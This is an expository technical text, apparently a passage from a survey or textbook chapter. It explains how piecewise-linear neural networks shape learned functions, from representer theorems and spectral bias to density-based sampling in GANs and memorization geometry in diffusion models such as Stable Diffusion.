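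With several inputs, each first-layer neuron folds the function along a hyperplane, and the size of the fold is |v| times the length of w. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extends the one-input result using the Radon transform, which integrates a function over every hyperplane. After a filtering step, the second derivative with respect to the hyperplane's offset turns each neuron into a spike at its own direction and offset. The sizes of these spikes add up to the total slope change for several inputs.

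Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?*, restate their theorem for a single hidden layer. Among the functions that fit N points in d dimensions with the smallest total slope change, at least one is a ReLU network with a skip connection and at most N − (d + 1) neurons. With one input, this means at most one bend for three points and two for four, as in the examples above. The theorem requires an unpenalized skip connection and N greater than d + 1.

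Unser (2018), in *A representer theorem for deep neural networks*, studies deep networks that learn their activation functions as well as their weights. The training penalty includes the total change in slope of each neuron's activation function. Unser proves that if an optimal network exists, there is one in which every activation function is piecewise linear with at most M − 2 bends, where M is the number of training points.

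The proof treats one neuron at a time. In an optimal network, each neuron has an input and an output at each of the M training points. Any activation function that passes through these M pairs leaves the training error unchanged, so the neuron can use one with the smallest total slope change. The result for one variable shows that a piecewise linear function achieves this minimum.

Unser requires each neuron's weight vector to have length 1, since otherwise larger weights could compensate for smaller activation functions. *Analysis of Structured Deep Kernel Networks* (2021) points out that the theorem covers the activation functions but not the linear layers. Unser chose the penalty partly because piecewise linear activations work well in practice, so the theorem is not independent evidence that they are the right choice. It does show that this penalty leads to piecewise linear activations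 even when any other shape is allowed.

### What the deep theorem leaves undetermined

Parhi and Nowak also prove a theorem for deep networks with fixed activation functions. They build a function by composing several stages, fix the number of values that pass between stages, and add up a penalty for each stage. One optimal solution is a deep ReLU network with a skip connection in every stage. The proof again fixes values at the training points, this time the values passed between stages, and replaces each stage with a minimum-penalty function that fits them.

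Unlike ordinary weight decay, this penalty includes the affine part of each stage, and when a neuron has several outgoing weights, it squares the sum of their absolute values instead of summing their squares.

Another limitation is that a small penalty in each stage does not guarantee a small total slope change in the whole function. The tent map 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) has a penalty of 6 as a single stage, so ten in sequence have a penalty of 60. Together they compute a sawtooth with 1,023 bends between 0 and 1, each of which changes the slope by 2,048. The total slope change over that interval is 2,095,104, and a network with one hidden layer would need a penalty at least that large to compute the same function. Weight decay therefore discourages highly oscillating functions less in deep networks than in shallow ones.

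### From best solutions to gradient descent

These theorems describe global minimizers, the weights with the lowest possible penalized loss. Because the loss is not convex, gradient descent may stop elsewhere, and Parhi and Nowak state that their results do not cover the training algorithm. The experiment with ten points shows that training can reach a global minimum in a small problem, but is weak evidence about large networks.

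Without weight decay, gradient descent may not balance the weights of a single neuron. For a neuron v·ReLU(wx − b), rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, so gradient descent with very small steps keeps w² + b² − v² constant. The final weights therefore depend on the initial ones, and two networks that start with the same function but differently scaled weights can end with different functions.

Networks often generalize well without any explicit penalty, so training itself must favour some functions over others. This preference is called implicit bias. In their 2024 survey, Balestriero and colleagues say that understanding it is an important open problem.

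### Low frequencies first

In experiments, gradient-trained networks show a strong tendency to learn low frequencies before high ones, which is called spectral bias. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 neurons to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles on the unit interval, from 200 equally spaced samples. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, so the order did not simply follow the size of the error.

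High frequencies are harder to learn, possibly because they require more total change in slope. A sine wave with k cycles on the unit interval and amplitude 1 has a total slope change of 8πk², which is about 628 for 5 cycles and 62,832 for 50. A network with small initial weights usually has to increase them considerably to produce the 50-cycle wave. Rahaman and colleagues found that the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix increased as the network fitted higher frequencies.

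They also derive the Fourier transform of a ReLU network from its regions. In most directions, the strength of a frequency k falls as 1/k^(d+1) for d inputs, but in directions perpendicular to the walls between regions it can fall as slowly as 1/k². The number of regions and the steepest slope limit the size of these components. This is a plausible reason for spectral bias, but it does not fully explain the order of learning. The limit on the slope grows exponentially with depth, and the tent map shows that a deep network can be very steep with moderate weights.

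In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues randomly perturbed the weights of a trained network. The high frequencies deteriorated much more than the low ones, which suggests that producing high frequencies requires more precise coordination among the weights.

Spectral bias also affects how networks learn from noisy labels. Rahaman and colleagues trained the same architecture to distinguish two classes of MNIST digits after adding a wave to the target values. Low-frequency noise damaged performance on clean validation data because the network learned the noise early. With high-frequency noise, validation error fell as the network learned the true classes, then rose as it learned the noise. Stopping training at the lowest validation error therefore removed much of the harm from high-frequency noise but not from low-frequency noise.

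The effect depends on how the data lie in the input space. Rahaman and colleagues report that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a more complicated curved surface. For example, suppose the inputs lie on a curve that crosses a plane 50 times, and the target is the signed distance from the plane. The target oscillates rapidly along the curve, but it is a single affine function of the input coordinates.

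Piecewise linearity alone does not cause spectral bias. The essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* cites Hong and colleagues (2022), who removed the bias with a hat-shaped activation function that is also piecewise linear, and Tancik and colleagues (2020), who removed it by encoding the inputs as sine waves. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) also discusses such encodings, called Fourier embeddings, alongside spectral bias. The preference for low frequencies therefore depends on the activation function, the input coordinates and gradient descent.

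### How batch normalization places the walls

Architecture also influences where a network's regions lie, even before the network learns from the labels. A neuron with batch normalization switches where p(u − m)/s + q = 0, where m and s are the batch mean and standard deviation of its input u, and p and q are the learned scale and shift. If q is zero, the neuron switches where u = m, which is a hyperplane in the layer's input space that passes through the average of the batch.

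Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Batch Normalization Explained*, prove that this position minimizes the sum of the squared perpendicular distances from the wall to the data, a criterion called total least squares. The proof uses the fact that the mean of a set of numbers minimizes the sum of squared deviations. The result holds for any nonzero weight vector, including a random one, because batch normalization moves the wall without changing its direction.

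A wall can satisfy this criterion without being close to any training example. If half the data lie at −1 and half at 1, the best wall lies at 0, with an average squared distance of 1. Moving it to either group would raise the average to 2. In this case, batch normalization places the wall in the gap between the groups, which is useful if they belong to different classes.

The theorem also depends on setting q to zero. In a network with one input and training values 0, 1 and 2, this would put every first-layer bend at the mean, x = 1. A nonzero q moves the bend away from the mean by |q/p| standard deviations. Balestriero and Baraniuk report that fixing q at zero had a negligible effect on accuracy in their tests, but training normally adjusts q.

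With the weights and earlier layers fixed, subtracting the mean in a deeper layer moves its folded walls towards the training data in the original input space. Dividing by s leaves that layer's walls in place but changes how the walls of later layers fold. Regions therefore become denser around the data even in a network with random weights. Humayun and colleagues confirmed this concentration of regions by comparing networks with and without batch normalization, and it is relevant to the late phases of training.

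During training, m and s vary from batch to batch, so the walls shift slightly at every step. Balestriero and Baraniuk argue that these random shifts increase the distance between the decision boundary and the training examples, which reduces overfitting. Other researchers attribute the benefits of batch normalization to a smoother loss. Balestriero and Baraniuk reply that smoothing the loss cannot be the only effect of batch normalization, because it also improves networks with skip connections, whose loss is already easier to minimize.

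### How skip connections shape the loss

Riedi and colleagues proved that skip connections improve the loss landscape. For squared error, the piecewise affine description suggests how. If the activation patterns and the weights of all but one layer stay fixed, the network's output is an affine function of the remaining layer's weights, so the squared error is a quadratic function of them. When those weights change enough to switch a neuron on or off at a training point, a different quadratic function applies. The loss is therefore piecewise quadratic in that layer's weights.

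The loss is piecewise quadratic in the weights of one layer, but not in all the weights together. For a network v·ReLU(wx) with one training point, x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is (vw − 1)² when w is positive. This is quadratic in v or w alone but has degree four in both. At v = w = 0.1, the loss curves upwards if we change either weight alone, but curves downwards if we increase both equally. A claim about the quadratic pieces of one layer therefore does not describe the whole loss surface.

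For a single layer, the curvature of the loss depends partly on the slope matrix M of the layers that follow. If M shrinks some directions much more than others, the loss is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Gradient descent then needs small steps to stay stable in the steep directions, so it progresses slowly in the flat ones. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, measures this problem.

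Suppose M comes from a single later layer that multiplies one direction by 0.5 and another by 0.01. The ratio of these factors is 50, and because the loss is quadratic, they contribute the square of that, 2,500, to the curvature ratio. A skip connection around the layer adds 1 to each factor, giving 1.5 and 1.01, and reduces this contribution to 2.2.

More generally, if a layer's slope matrix A stretches every vector by a factor of at most a, where a < 1, then I + A stretches every vector by a factor between 1 − a and 1 + a. The layer therefore contributes a factor of at most ((1 + a)/(1 − a))² to the curvature ratio. These limits multiply across layers, so the guarantee weakens with depth unless a is small. If a is 1 or more, no such limit exists, because A can equal −I and cancel the skip connection. The curvature also depends on the training inputs to the layer, and a skip connection after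 the layer cannot correct an uneven spread in those inputs.

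## How a generative network spreads probability over its outputs

The slope matrices of an image generator affect how often it produces each kind of image. A generator is a network that maps a latent vector, a list of random numbers, to an output. Two common designs are the generative adversarial network (GAN) and the variational autoencoder (VAE). A GAN trains the generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. A VAE trains the generator to reconstruct real images from latent vectors that an encoder network produces.

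### A surface of flat pieces

A generator with piecewise affine layers computes one map Az + c on each region of its latent space. Each column of A is the direction in which the output moves when one latent number increases. The map turns each region into a flat piece in the space of outputs, and because the generator is continuous, neighbouring pieces join to form a surface. With two latent numbers, this surface is a faceted sheet. Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk (2020) worked out the geometry of these surfaces in *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks*.

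A piece cannot have more dimensions than the latent vector has entries, or than any layer has active ReLUs in that region. If the data vary in more directions than this, the surface cannot pass through all the data points. Balestriero and colleagues tested this on data from a flat five-dimensional set. Generators with fewer than five latent dimensions made larger errors as the number of training examples rose, while those with five or more could fit every example.

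### Singular values and the density rule

The singular values of a slope matrix A are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions, so their product is the factor by which it stretches volume. A generator's slope matrix usually has many more rows than columns, so it has no determinant, but we can compute the volume factor from the square matrix AᵀA. If A = USVᵀ, where S is the diagonal matrix of singular values and U and V have orthonormal columns, then AᵀA = VS²Vᵀ. The determinant of AᵀA is the product of the squared singular values, so the volume factor is √det(AᵀA).

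For example, let A have the columns (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Then AᵀA has 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and its determinant is 3. The singular values are √3 and 1, so A turns a square of area 1 into a parallelogram of area √3.

Stretching a region spreads its probability more thinly. A small latent patch with volume v and density p(z) carries the probability p(z)v. The generator spreads this over a volume of v√det(AᵀA), so the density of the output is

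p(z)/√det(AᵀA).

The rule requires that every slope matrix have full column rank, meaning no latent direction is lost, and that no two pieces of the surface overlap. If a region loses a direction, its probability falls on a set with no volume, where no density exists. For instance, if a generator has one latent number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and all its ReLUs are off when that number is between 0 and 0.1, it produces the same output a tenth of the time. Where two pieces overlap, their densities add.

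This is the change-of-variables formula from calculus, so it also holds for smooth generators, although their stretching factor can vary within a region.

If the latent distribution is uniform, the output density is constant on each piece. Many generators instead use Gaussian latents, which are most common near the origin. The logarithm of the output density is then

−½‖z‖² − (log σ₁ + log σ₂ + …) + a constant,

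where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values. An output can therefore be common because its latent vector is near the origin or because the generator stretches its region very little. With one latent number, an output from z = 2 is as likely as one from z = 0 only if the slope at 2 is e⁻² = 0.135 times the slope at 0.

### A generator with two pieces

Take a latent number z drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the generator

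x = ReLU(z) + 3ReLU(z − ½).

Its slope is 1 on the first half of the latent interval and 4 on the second. The first half maps to outputs between 0 and 0.5, and the second to outputs between 0.5 and 2.5. Each half has probability 0.5, so the density is 0.5/0.5 = 1 on the first piece and 0.5/2 = ¼ on the second, which matches the rule.

To make the outputs uniform, we have to give each piece a probability proportional to its length. The second piece has length 2 out of a total of 2.5, so we must choose the second half of the latent interval with probability 0.8.

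This also maximizes the output's entropy, which measures how widely its probability is spread. Balestriero and colleagues prove that the output's entropy equals the latent entropy plus the average logarithm of the stretching factor. In this example, the output's entropy is 0 + ½ln 1 + ½ln 4 = 0.69, while uniform outputs would have an entropy of ln 2.5 = 0.92.

### Making the outputs uniform

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *MaGNET*, turned this calculation into a sampling method for trained generators. The name is short for "maximum entropy generative network", and the method needs no retraining:

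1. Draw a large number N of latent vectors uniformly.
2. Compute the Jacobian of the generator at each one, and from it the stretching factor √det(AᵀA).
3. Choose latent vectors from this collection, with repetition allowed, with probabilities proportional to their factors, and generate the corresponding outputs.

Because the Jacobian gives the slope matrix, the method never has to list the regions. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses the exponentials of the factors as weights, which would not give uniform outputs. In the two-piece example it would choose the second half with probability 0.95.)

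Large generators require approximations. For StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces photographs of faces, Humayun and colleagues first projected each image onto 256 random directions and then multiplied together only the 30 largest singular values. Omitting the smaller ones is harmless if they are nearly the same in every region, because they then multiply all the weights by the same number. The proof of uniformity does not cover cases where they differ between regions.

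StyleGAN2 uses one network to turn a latent vector into a style vector and another to turn the style vector into an image. Humayun and colleagues used a version trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs from Flickr, and labeled the generated faces by gender with an automatic classifier from Microsoft. With standard sampling, 67% were labeled female and 33% male. When they made the distribution of style vectors uniform, the split became 60% to 40%.

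The 2024 survey by Balestriero and colleagues reports that MaGNET produces 41% more male faces. This seems to misread the original result, in which the gap between the shares of male and female faces shrank by 41%, from 34 percentage points to 20. The share of male faces rose from 33% to 40%, an increase of about 21%.

The gender result also comes from sampling style vectors uniformly, which does not make the distribution of images uniform. Applying MaGNET to the whole generator mainly increased the variety of backgrounds, accessories and other physical details.

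Computing the Jacobians takes most of the time. Precision and recall, which measure the quality and variety of the images, stopped changing at about N = 250,000. Each StyleGAN2 Jacobian took about five seconds on one graphics processor, so computing all 250,000 takes 14 days, according to the supplement to *Polarity Sampling* (2022). This is done only once for each generator, and takes less time than a single training run of StyleGAN2, which takes 35 days.

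### Favouring typical or rare outputs

In *Polarity Sampling*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk extended the method by choosing latent vectors with weights proportional to s^ρ, where s is the stretching factor and ρ is a chosen power they call the polarity. The output density is the latent density divided by s, so it is proportional to s^(ρ−1). Negative values of ρ favour outputs that are already common, and values above 1 make the rarest outputs the most common.

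The papers write the exponent in different ways. *Polarity Sampling* uses det(AᵀA)^(ρ/2) for the latent weight, which is s^ρ, so the outputs are uniform at ρ = 1. The 2024 survey uses det(AᵀA)^ρ, which is s^(2ρ), so there they are uniform at ρ = ½. In both papers, ρ = 0 leaves the latent distribution uniform. In the two-piece example, the settings correspond as follows:

| ρ in *Polarity Sampling* | ρ in the 2024 survey | Probability of the second half | Density on the first piece | Density on the second piece |
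|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −½ | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | ½ | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

If a generator normally uses Gaussian latents, the method can't give both its usual output distribution at ρ = 0 and a uniform one at ρ = 1. Drawing the initial latents from the Gaussian gives the usual distribution at ρ = 0, but leaves the outputs at ρ = 1 weighted by the Gaussian density. Drawing them uniformly makes the outputs uniform at ρ = 1, but the distribution at ρ = 0 is then no longer the usual one.

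Humayun and colleagues scored the method with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a classifier called Inception computes from real and generated images. Lower scores are better. The researchers could also measure the stretching factor in a space other than pixel space, such as the space of style vectors or of a classifier's features.

| Generator and training images | Where they measured stretching | ρ | FID before | FID after |
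|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, faces (FFHQ) | Inception features | 0.01 | 2.74 | 2.57 |
| StyleGAN2, faces (FFHQ) | pixels | 0.01 | 2.74 | 2.66 |
| StyleGAN3, faces (FFHQ) | VGG features | −0.01 | 2.88 | 2.71 |
| StyleGAN2, cars | style vectors | 0.01 | 2.34 | 2.27 |
| StyleGAN3, animal faces | VGG features | −0.001 | 4.05 | 3.95 |
| BigGAN-deep, ImageNet | pixels | 0.0065 | 6.86 | 6.82 |

Some of these were the best scores for their datasets at the time, but they are weak evidence that the density rule improves image quality. The gains are small, and the best ρ is close to zero and differs in sign between models. The largest gain on FFHQ for StyleGAN2 also comes from adjusting the distribution of Inception features, which is what FID measures.

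Larger values of ρ have a clearer effect. The supplement to *Polarity Sampling* reports these results for ProGAN, an older generator of celebrity faces. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble generated ones.

| ρ | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12.65 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 7.37 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
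| 1 | 17.96 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Favouring common outputs improves image quality but reduces variety, and sampling outputs uniformly does the opposite. Truncation, the standard way to trade variety for quality, keeps latent or style vectors close to their average. On several StyleGAN models, polarity sampling gave more variety than truncation at the same quality. It also works on ProGAN, where truncation has almost no effect.

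### What followed

Both methods date from 2022. By 2024, diffusion models had become the usual choice for images, so Balestriero and colleagues described GANs and VAEs as the state of the art "until recently". Later work on diffusion models uses local scaling, the logarithm of the stretching factor, alongside measures of rank and complexity.

*Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs* (2024) uses the StyleGAN2 Jacobians that Humayun and colleagues published to compare polarity sampling with its own method for producing rare images. It points out that polarity sampling needs a large number of precomputed Jacobians to produce many rare images, because it can only select from latent vectors already drawn.

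### Uniform outputs and fair outputs

The density rule is an identity, so it describes how a generator encodes the frequencies of its outputs but doesn't explain where those frequencies come from. A generator trained mostly on smiling faces learns to produce mostly smiling faces, and it does this through its slope matrices. MaGNET removes the effect of these frequencies, but it gives each group a share proportional to the volume the group occupies on the surface.

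Uniform sampling may not represent groups fairly. Suppose the two pieces in the example represent two groups of people, each making up half the population. Standard sampling produces them equally often, while uniform sampling produces 20% from one and 80% from the other. Humayun and colleagues acknowledge that uniform sampling represents groups equally only if they occupy equal volumes. They apply the method to StyleGAN2's style vectors because they expect attributes to occupy similar volumes there, but the 60–40 split shows that this is only partly true. Uniform sampling also reproduces the proportions in a real population only by coincidence.

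### When the surface is wrong

Humayun and colleagues prove that MaGNET samples uniformly from the true data surface, regardless of bias in the training set, if the generator's surface contains the true one. If the generator's surface is larger, some samples fall outside the true surface, and only the rest are uniformly distributed over it.

The training set can also be too biased for the generator to learn the right surface, and MaGNET's reweighting cannot recover outputs that the generator never learned to produce. Humayun and colleagues trained a VAE on images of the digit 8 in different colours, most of them cyan. MaGNET made the colours roughly uniform, except around red, which had few training examples.

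In another test, they counted how many generated digits lay close to each of 10,000 training digits. With standard sampling, some training digits had hundreds of close neighbours, while with MaGNET none had more than about a dozen. This is consistent with uniform sampling, but the counts would also fall if many samples had moved away from the training digits. For celebrity faces, MaGNET did increase the number of images that were not celebrity faces.

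Nobody knows the true surface for photographs, so we cannot directly measure how far a generator's outputs are from it. *Manifold-Aligned Generative Transport* (2026) tests GANs, diffusion models and other generators on synthetic shapes such as spirals and a torus, and counts the samples that land more than 0.1 from the shape.

### Density and typical images

An image can have high density in pixel space without looking typical to a person. Shifting a fine black-and-white checkerboard by one square changes every pixel as much as possible, but the pattern looks the same. Closing someone's eyes in a photograph changes few pixels but is obvious. Kinds of image with little pixel variation occupy little volume, so their density is high even if they are no more common than others.

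The outputs at very negative ρ fit this explanation. With ρ this low, a VAE trained on coloured MNIST digits produced mostly 1s, although MNIST contains the ten digits in roughly equal numbers. Humayun and colleagues note that 1 varies least of the ten. BigGAN produced animals with almost no background, and StyleGAN3 produced animal faces with smoother textures, both of which leave fewer pixels free to vary.

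The way we measure distance between outputs also affects which ones have the highest density. In the two-piece example, suppose we measure the outputs on a scale that stretches the first piece by a factor of 16. The slopes become 16 and 4, so the densities become 1/16 and ¼, and the second piece is now denser. The generator and the frequency of every output are unchanged. This is why polarity sampling gives different results for pixels, style vectors and classifier features. Classifier features may be closer to human perception, but we can't use the density rule to decide which space is right.

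The supplement reports that, in the VAE for coloured digits, outputs became steadily less likely under the model as ρ rose from −5 to 5. This supports the claim that the method controls density, but not the claim that high density means high quality.

### Data with gaps

A continuous generator with a connected latent space, which is the usual case, cannot produce two separate clusters with nothing in between. A continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set, so the generator's outputs must include a bridge between the clusters. Training can make samples on the bridge rare by strongly stretching the latent region that maps to it, but cannot remove the bridge.

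For example, suppose the data lie between 0 and 1 and between 9 and 10, and the latent number z is uniform between 0 and 1. To put only 1% of its samples on the bridge from 1 to 9, the generator's output must change by 8 while z changes by 0.01, which requires a slope of 800. Halving the share of bad samples requires doubling the slope. Weight decay works against this because it penalizes changes in slope, which already total about 1,600 at the two ends of the bridge when the slope is 800.

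Balestriero and colleagues observed this problem in a GAN that they trained on 25 separate clusters. Its stretching factor ranged from about 0.002 to 55 across the latent space, but many samples still landed between the clusters. Most of these samples came from regions with a large factor.

MaGNET makes the problem much worse because it gives the most weight to the regions the generator stretches most. In the example with two clusters, the bridge makes up 8 of the surface's 10 units of length, so uniform sampling would put 80% of the outputs on it instead of 1%. Humayun and colleagues therefore advise against uniform sampling when the data have known gaps. Generators that also take a class label as input have a separate surface for each class, so they need no bridges between classes. Gaps within a class still cause the same problem.

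## Image quality, diversity and memorization in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps, using a network trained to estimate the noise in an image. Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models, takes these steps in a compressed latent space, and a separate decoder network turns the final latent vector into pixels.

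In *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?*, Humayun, Amara and colleagues (2025) tested whether the slope matrix near a latent vector predicts the quality, variety or originality of the resulting image. They measured three quantities, which they call descriptors, on three models: a small DDPM (the basic diffusion model design) that generates points in the plane, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, and Stable Diffusion 1.4.

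### Three descriptors

Local scaling is the logarithm of the stretching factor in the density rule. If the slope matrix A has nonzero singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, local scaling is

log √det(AᵀA) = log σ₁ + log σ₂ + ….

Local rank is an effective count of the directions in which the output varies. If αᵢ is the share σᵢ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …), the local rank is

exp(−α₁ log α₁ − α₂ log α₂ − …).

Local rank equals the dimension of the generator's surface only when all the nonzero singular values are equal, although Humayun and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. For example, a matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has rank 2, but the values' shares of their sum are 0.75 and 0.25, which give a local rank of about 1.75.

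| Singular values | Local scaling | Local rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | −4.61 | 2.00 |
| 10 and 0.001 | −4.61 | 1.00 |

The matrices in the last two rows both shrink area by a factor of 100. With singular values of 0.1 and 0.1, the output still varies equally in two directions, while with 10 and 0.001, it varies almost entirely in one.

Local complexity is the number of regions that meet a small neighbourhood V of a latent vector z:

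δ(z) = Σ 1, summed over all regions that meet V(z).

In practice, Humayun and colleagues count the neurons whose inputs change sign between corners of the neighbourhood, as in their earlier work on classifiers. The values they plot for Stable Diffusion lie between 0.01 and 0.025, so they have evidently rescaled the count.

### What the descriptors measure in Stable Diffusion

For the points in the plane, Humayun and colleagues computed the descriptors on the denoising network at a chosen noise level. For the diffusion transformer, they used the transformer itself with the noise level set to zero. For Stable Diffusion, they used the decoder in all but one experiment.

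They interpret local scaling as a negative log-likelihood, so high values mark rare images. This follows from the density rule if the latent vectors are uniformly distributed, but Stable Diffusion's latent vectors come from its denoising network. An image with high local scaling can still be common if the network often produces that image's latent vector.

The decoder's size also makes local rank hard to measure. For a 512 × 512 image, the slope matrix has 786,432 rows and 16,384 columns, so Humayun and colleagues projected its output onto 120 random directions. The projected matrix has at most 120 nonzero singular values, which limits the local rank to 120. The local ranks plotted for their memorization experiment lie between 118.8 and 119.8. At a local rank of 119, the singular values typically differ from their average by only about 13%, so the measurement can't show how many dimensions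 the image surface has.

When the singular values are this similar, local scaling is close to 120 times the logarithm of a typical singular value. The plotted range of about −120 to −90 corresponds to typical values between 0.37 and 0.47. On Stable Diffusion, local scaling therefore mainly measures how strongly random mixtures of pixels respond to a small change in the latent vector.

### Texture, diversity and preference

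Humayun and colleagues encoded 20,000 ImageNet photographs into Stable Diffusion's latent space and sorted them by local scaling. Photographs with low values had simple backgrounds and a clear focus on the subject, while those with high values showed busier scenes. They then applied 16 kinds of corruption, at five levels of severity, to 10,000 photographs. Blurring lowered local scaling and adding noise raised it.

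To measure diversity, they sorted 50,000 real and generated ImageNet images into bins by local scaling and computed the Vendi score of each bin. This score estimates how many distinct images a set contains by applying the entropy formula used for local rank to a matrix of similarities between the images. The score rose from the lowest bins to the middle ones and fell in the highest. It followed a similar curve for 5,120 dog images from the diffusion transformer.

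The evidence on aesthetics is weaker. For generated images, scores from a model trained to predict human preferences rose slightly with local scaling, then dropped in the bins with the highest scaling. The trend for real photographs was noticeably different. Humayun and colleagues note that the scoring model was trained on synthetic images, so it may be unreliable on photographs.

Texture could explain most of these correlations across images. Detailed scenes can differ from one another in more ways than plain ones, so a bin of detailed images may have a higher Vendi score regardless of the decoder's geometry. The corruption test supports this explanation, because adding noise to a photograph raises local scaling without making the photograph more beautiful or original.

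### Inputs away from the learned surface

The small diffusion model learned to generate points along the outline of a dinosaur. Humayun and colleagues treated inputs within 0.05 of the training data as on the surface. At low noise levels, local scaling and local rank were lower on the surface than off it, and local complexity was higher. These differences grew during training and were largest at about 17% of the maximum noise level.

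Humayun and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Stable Diffusion's decoder when they took a flat slice through the latent vectors for "a cat", "a dog" and "a fox". Inside the triangle between these vectors, the decoded images were legible, local scaling and complexity were higher, and local rank was lower. Farther away, the images broke up and local scaling fell. If local scaling were the negative log-likelihood of an image, the broken images would be more likely than the legible ones.

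A high or low value therefore can't show that an input is off the surface without a reference for that particular network. With a reference, the descriptors together can separate ImageNet photographs, noisy copies of such photographs and chest X-rays into distinct clusters, although simple measures of texture might do the same. In the only Stable Diffusion experiment on a denoising network, which was trained on celebrity faces, differences in local scaling between faces and other data were also statistically significant at low noise levels.

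### Prompts that reproduce training images

Some prompts make Stable Diffusion reproduce a training image. Humayun and colleagues compared 100 such prompts with 100 ordinary captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and computed the decoder's descriptors at each of 50 denoising steps. The averages differed significantly, and the researchers describe the memorized trajectories as contracted and smooth. The 95% confidence intervals they plot don't measure how often the descriptors would classify a single image correctly.

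The decoder's slope matrix depends only on the decoder's weights and the latent vector. If a denoising network that had not been trained on the image produced the same latent vector by chance, all three descriptors would be identical. The descriptors can therefore detect memorization only indirectly, for instance because memorized images tend to be plainer than COCO photographs or because they become clear earlier in denoising.

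Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. Stronger guidance lowered average local scaling and local rank over 100 COCO prompts. The paper reports both an increase and a decrease in local complexity, so the effect of guidance on it is unclear.

### Changing local scaling during generation

To go beyond correlation, Humayun and colleagues changed local scaling while the model generated an image. Doing this directly would require second derivatives of the decoder, which are too expensive, so they trained a smaller network, called a reward model, to predict local scaling:

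1. They encoded up to 800,000 ImageNet images and added random amounts of noise to the latent vectors.
2. They computed the local scaling of each latent vector, which took about 3.9 seconds on Google's TPU v3 hardware, and divided the values into five bins.
3. They trained the reward model to predict the bin from the noisy latent vector.
4. During generation, they used the reward model's gradient to push the latent vector towards higher or lower bins.

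They tested this guidance on 2,560 images of dogs in unusual settings, using the same random seeds with and without it. Guiding toward higher local scaling raised the measured local scaling, the Vendi score and the preference score in most bins, even when the reward model was trained on only 50,000 images. The images gained sharper details and more texture, contrast and background objects. Guiding toward lower local scaling blurred the images, especially in the background.

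This is an intervention, so it shows that guidance from the reward model changes the images. Local scaling itself may not cause the improvement, though, because a network that predicts local scaling from an image probably relies on texture. One could test this by training another reward model on a simple measure of texture, such as compressed file size, and comparing the results.

The gains were largest for images that started with low local scaling. Any disturbance would produce some of that increase, since images selected for unusually low values tend to move back towards the average. Humayun and colleagues also report the guidance strength that raised local scaling the most in each bin.

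### Memorization as a loss of dimensions

*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) explains memorization by the dimension of the model's surface. It defines the local intrinsic dimension of an image as the number of independent ways the image can change while remaining on the surface. A model memorizes an image when this dimension is too low. If the dimension is zero, the model copies a training image exactly, while if it is low but nonzero, the colours may vary but the layout still matches a training image.

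The dimension can be too low for two reasons:

- The model overfits, so its dimension is lower than that of the true data.
- The true data have a low dimension at that point, and the model reproduces it correctly.

Ross and colleagues produced both cases with 100 training points, some on a circle and the rest exactly at its centre. One point on the circle happened to have no close neighbours, and the diffusion model generated near-copies of it with an estimated dimension of about 0. The circle has dimension 1, so this was overfitting. The model also reproduced the centre, where the true dimension is 0.

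A specific prompt adds constraints, so it can lower the dimension but not raise it. Even a perfect model has little freedom when the prompt is the title of Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. More training data can reduce overfitting, but it cannot prevent the model from reproducing a print named in the prompt.

To estimate the dimension on Stable Diffusion, Ross and colleagues used a method called FLIPD. It uses the score s, the gradient of the log density of noisy data, which a diffusion model's noise estimate provides after rescaling. For data in d dimensions and a small noise level σ, the estimate is

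d + σ²(tr ∇s + ‖s‖²),

where tr ∇s is the sum of the derivatives of each entry of s with respect to the matching coordinate. Suppose the data fill a straight line in the plane evenly. The score at a distance y from the line is −y/σ² in the perpendicular direction and zero along the line. On the line itself s is zero and tr ∇s is −1/σ², so the estimate is 2 − 1 = 1. Near an isolated memorized point, the score pulls inwards in both directions, tr ∇s is −2/σ², and the estimate is 0.

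### Tests of the dimension account

Ross and colleagues generated 50,000 images each from a diffusion model and a GAN, both trained on CIFAR10, and labelled the likely copies by hand. Memorized images generally had lower estimated dimensions than others. Near the exact copies, the training data also had a low dimension. The GAN's partial copies had lower estimated dimensions than its non-memorized images, even though the training data around them were about as varied as elsewhere, which indicates overfitting.

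In a comparison of 86 memorized training images with 4,251 others on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the memorized images had relatively low dimension estimates. No method for estimating the true dimension of the data works at this scale, so the comparison could not show whether the low estimates came from overfitting or from data that is itself low-dimensional.

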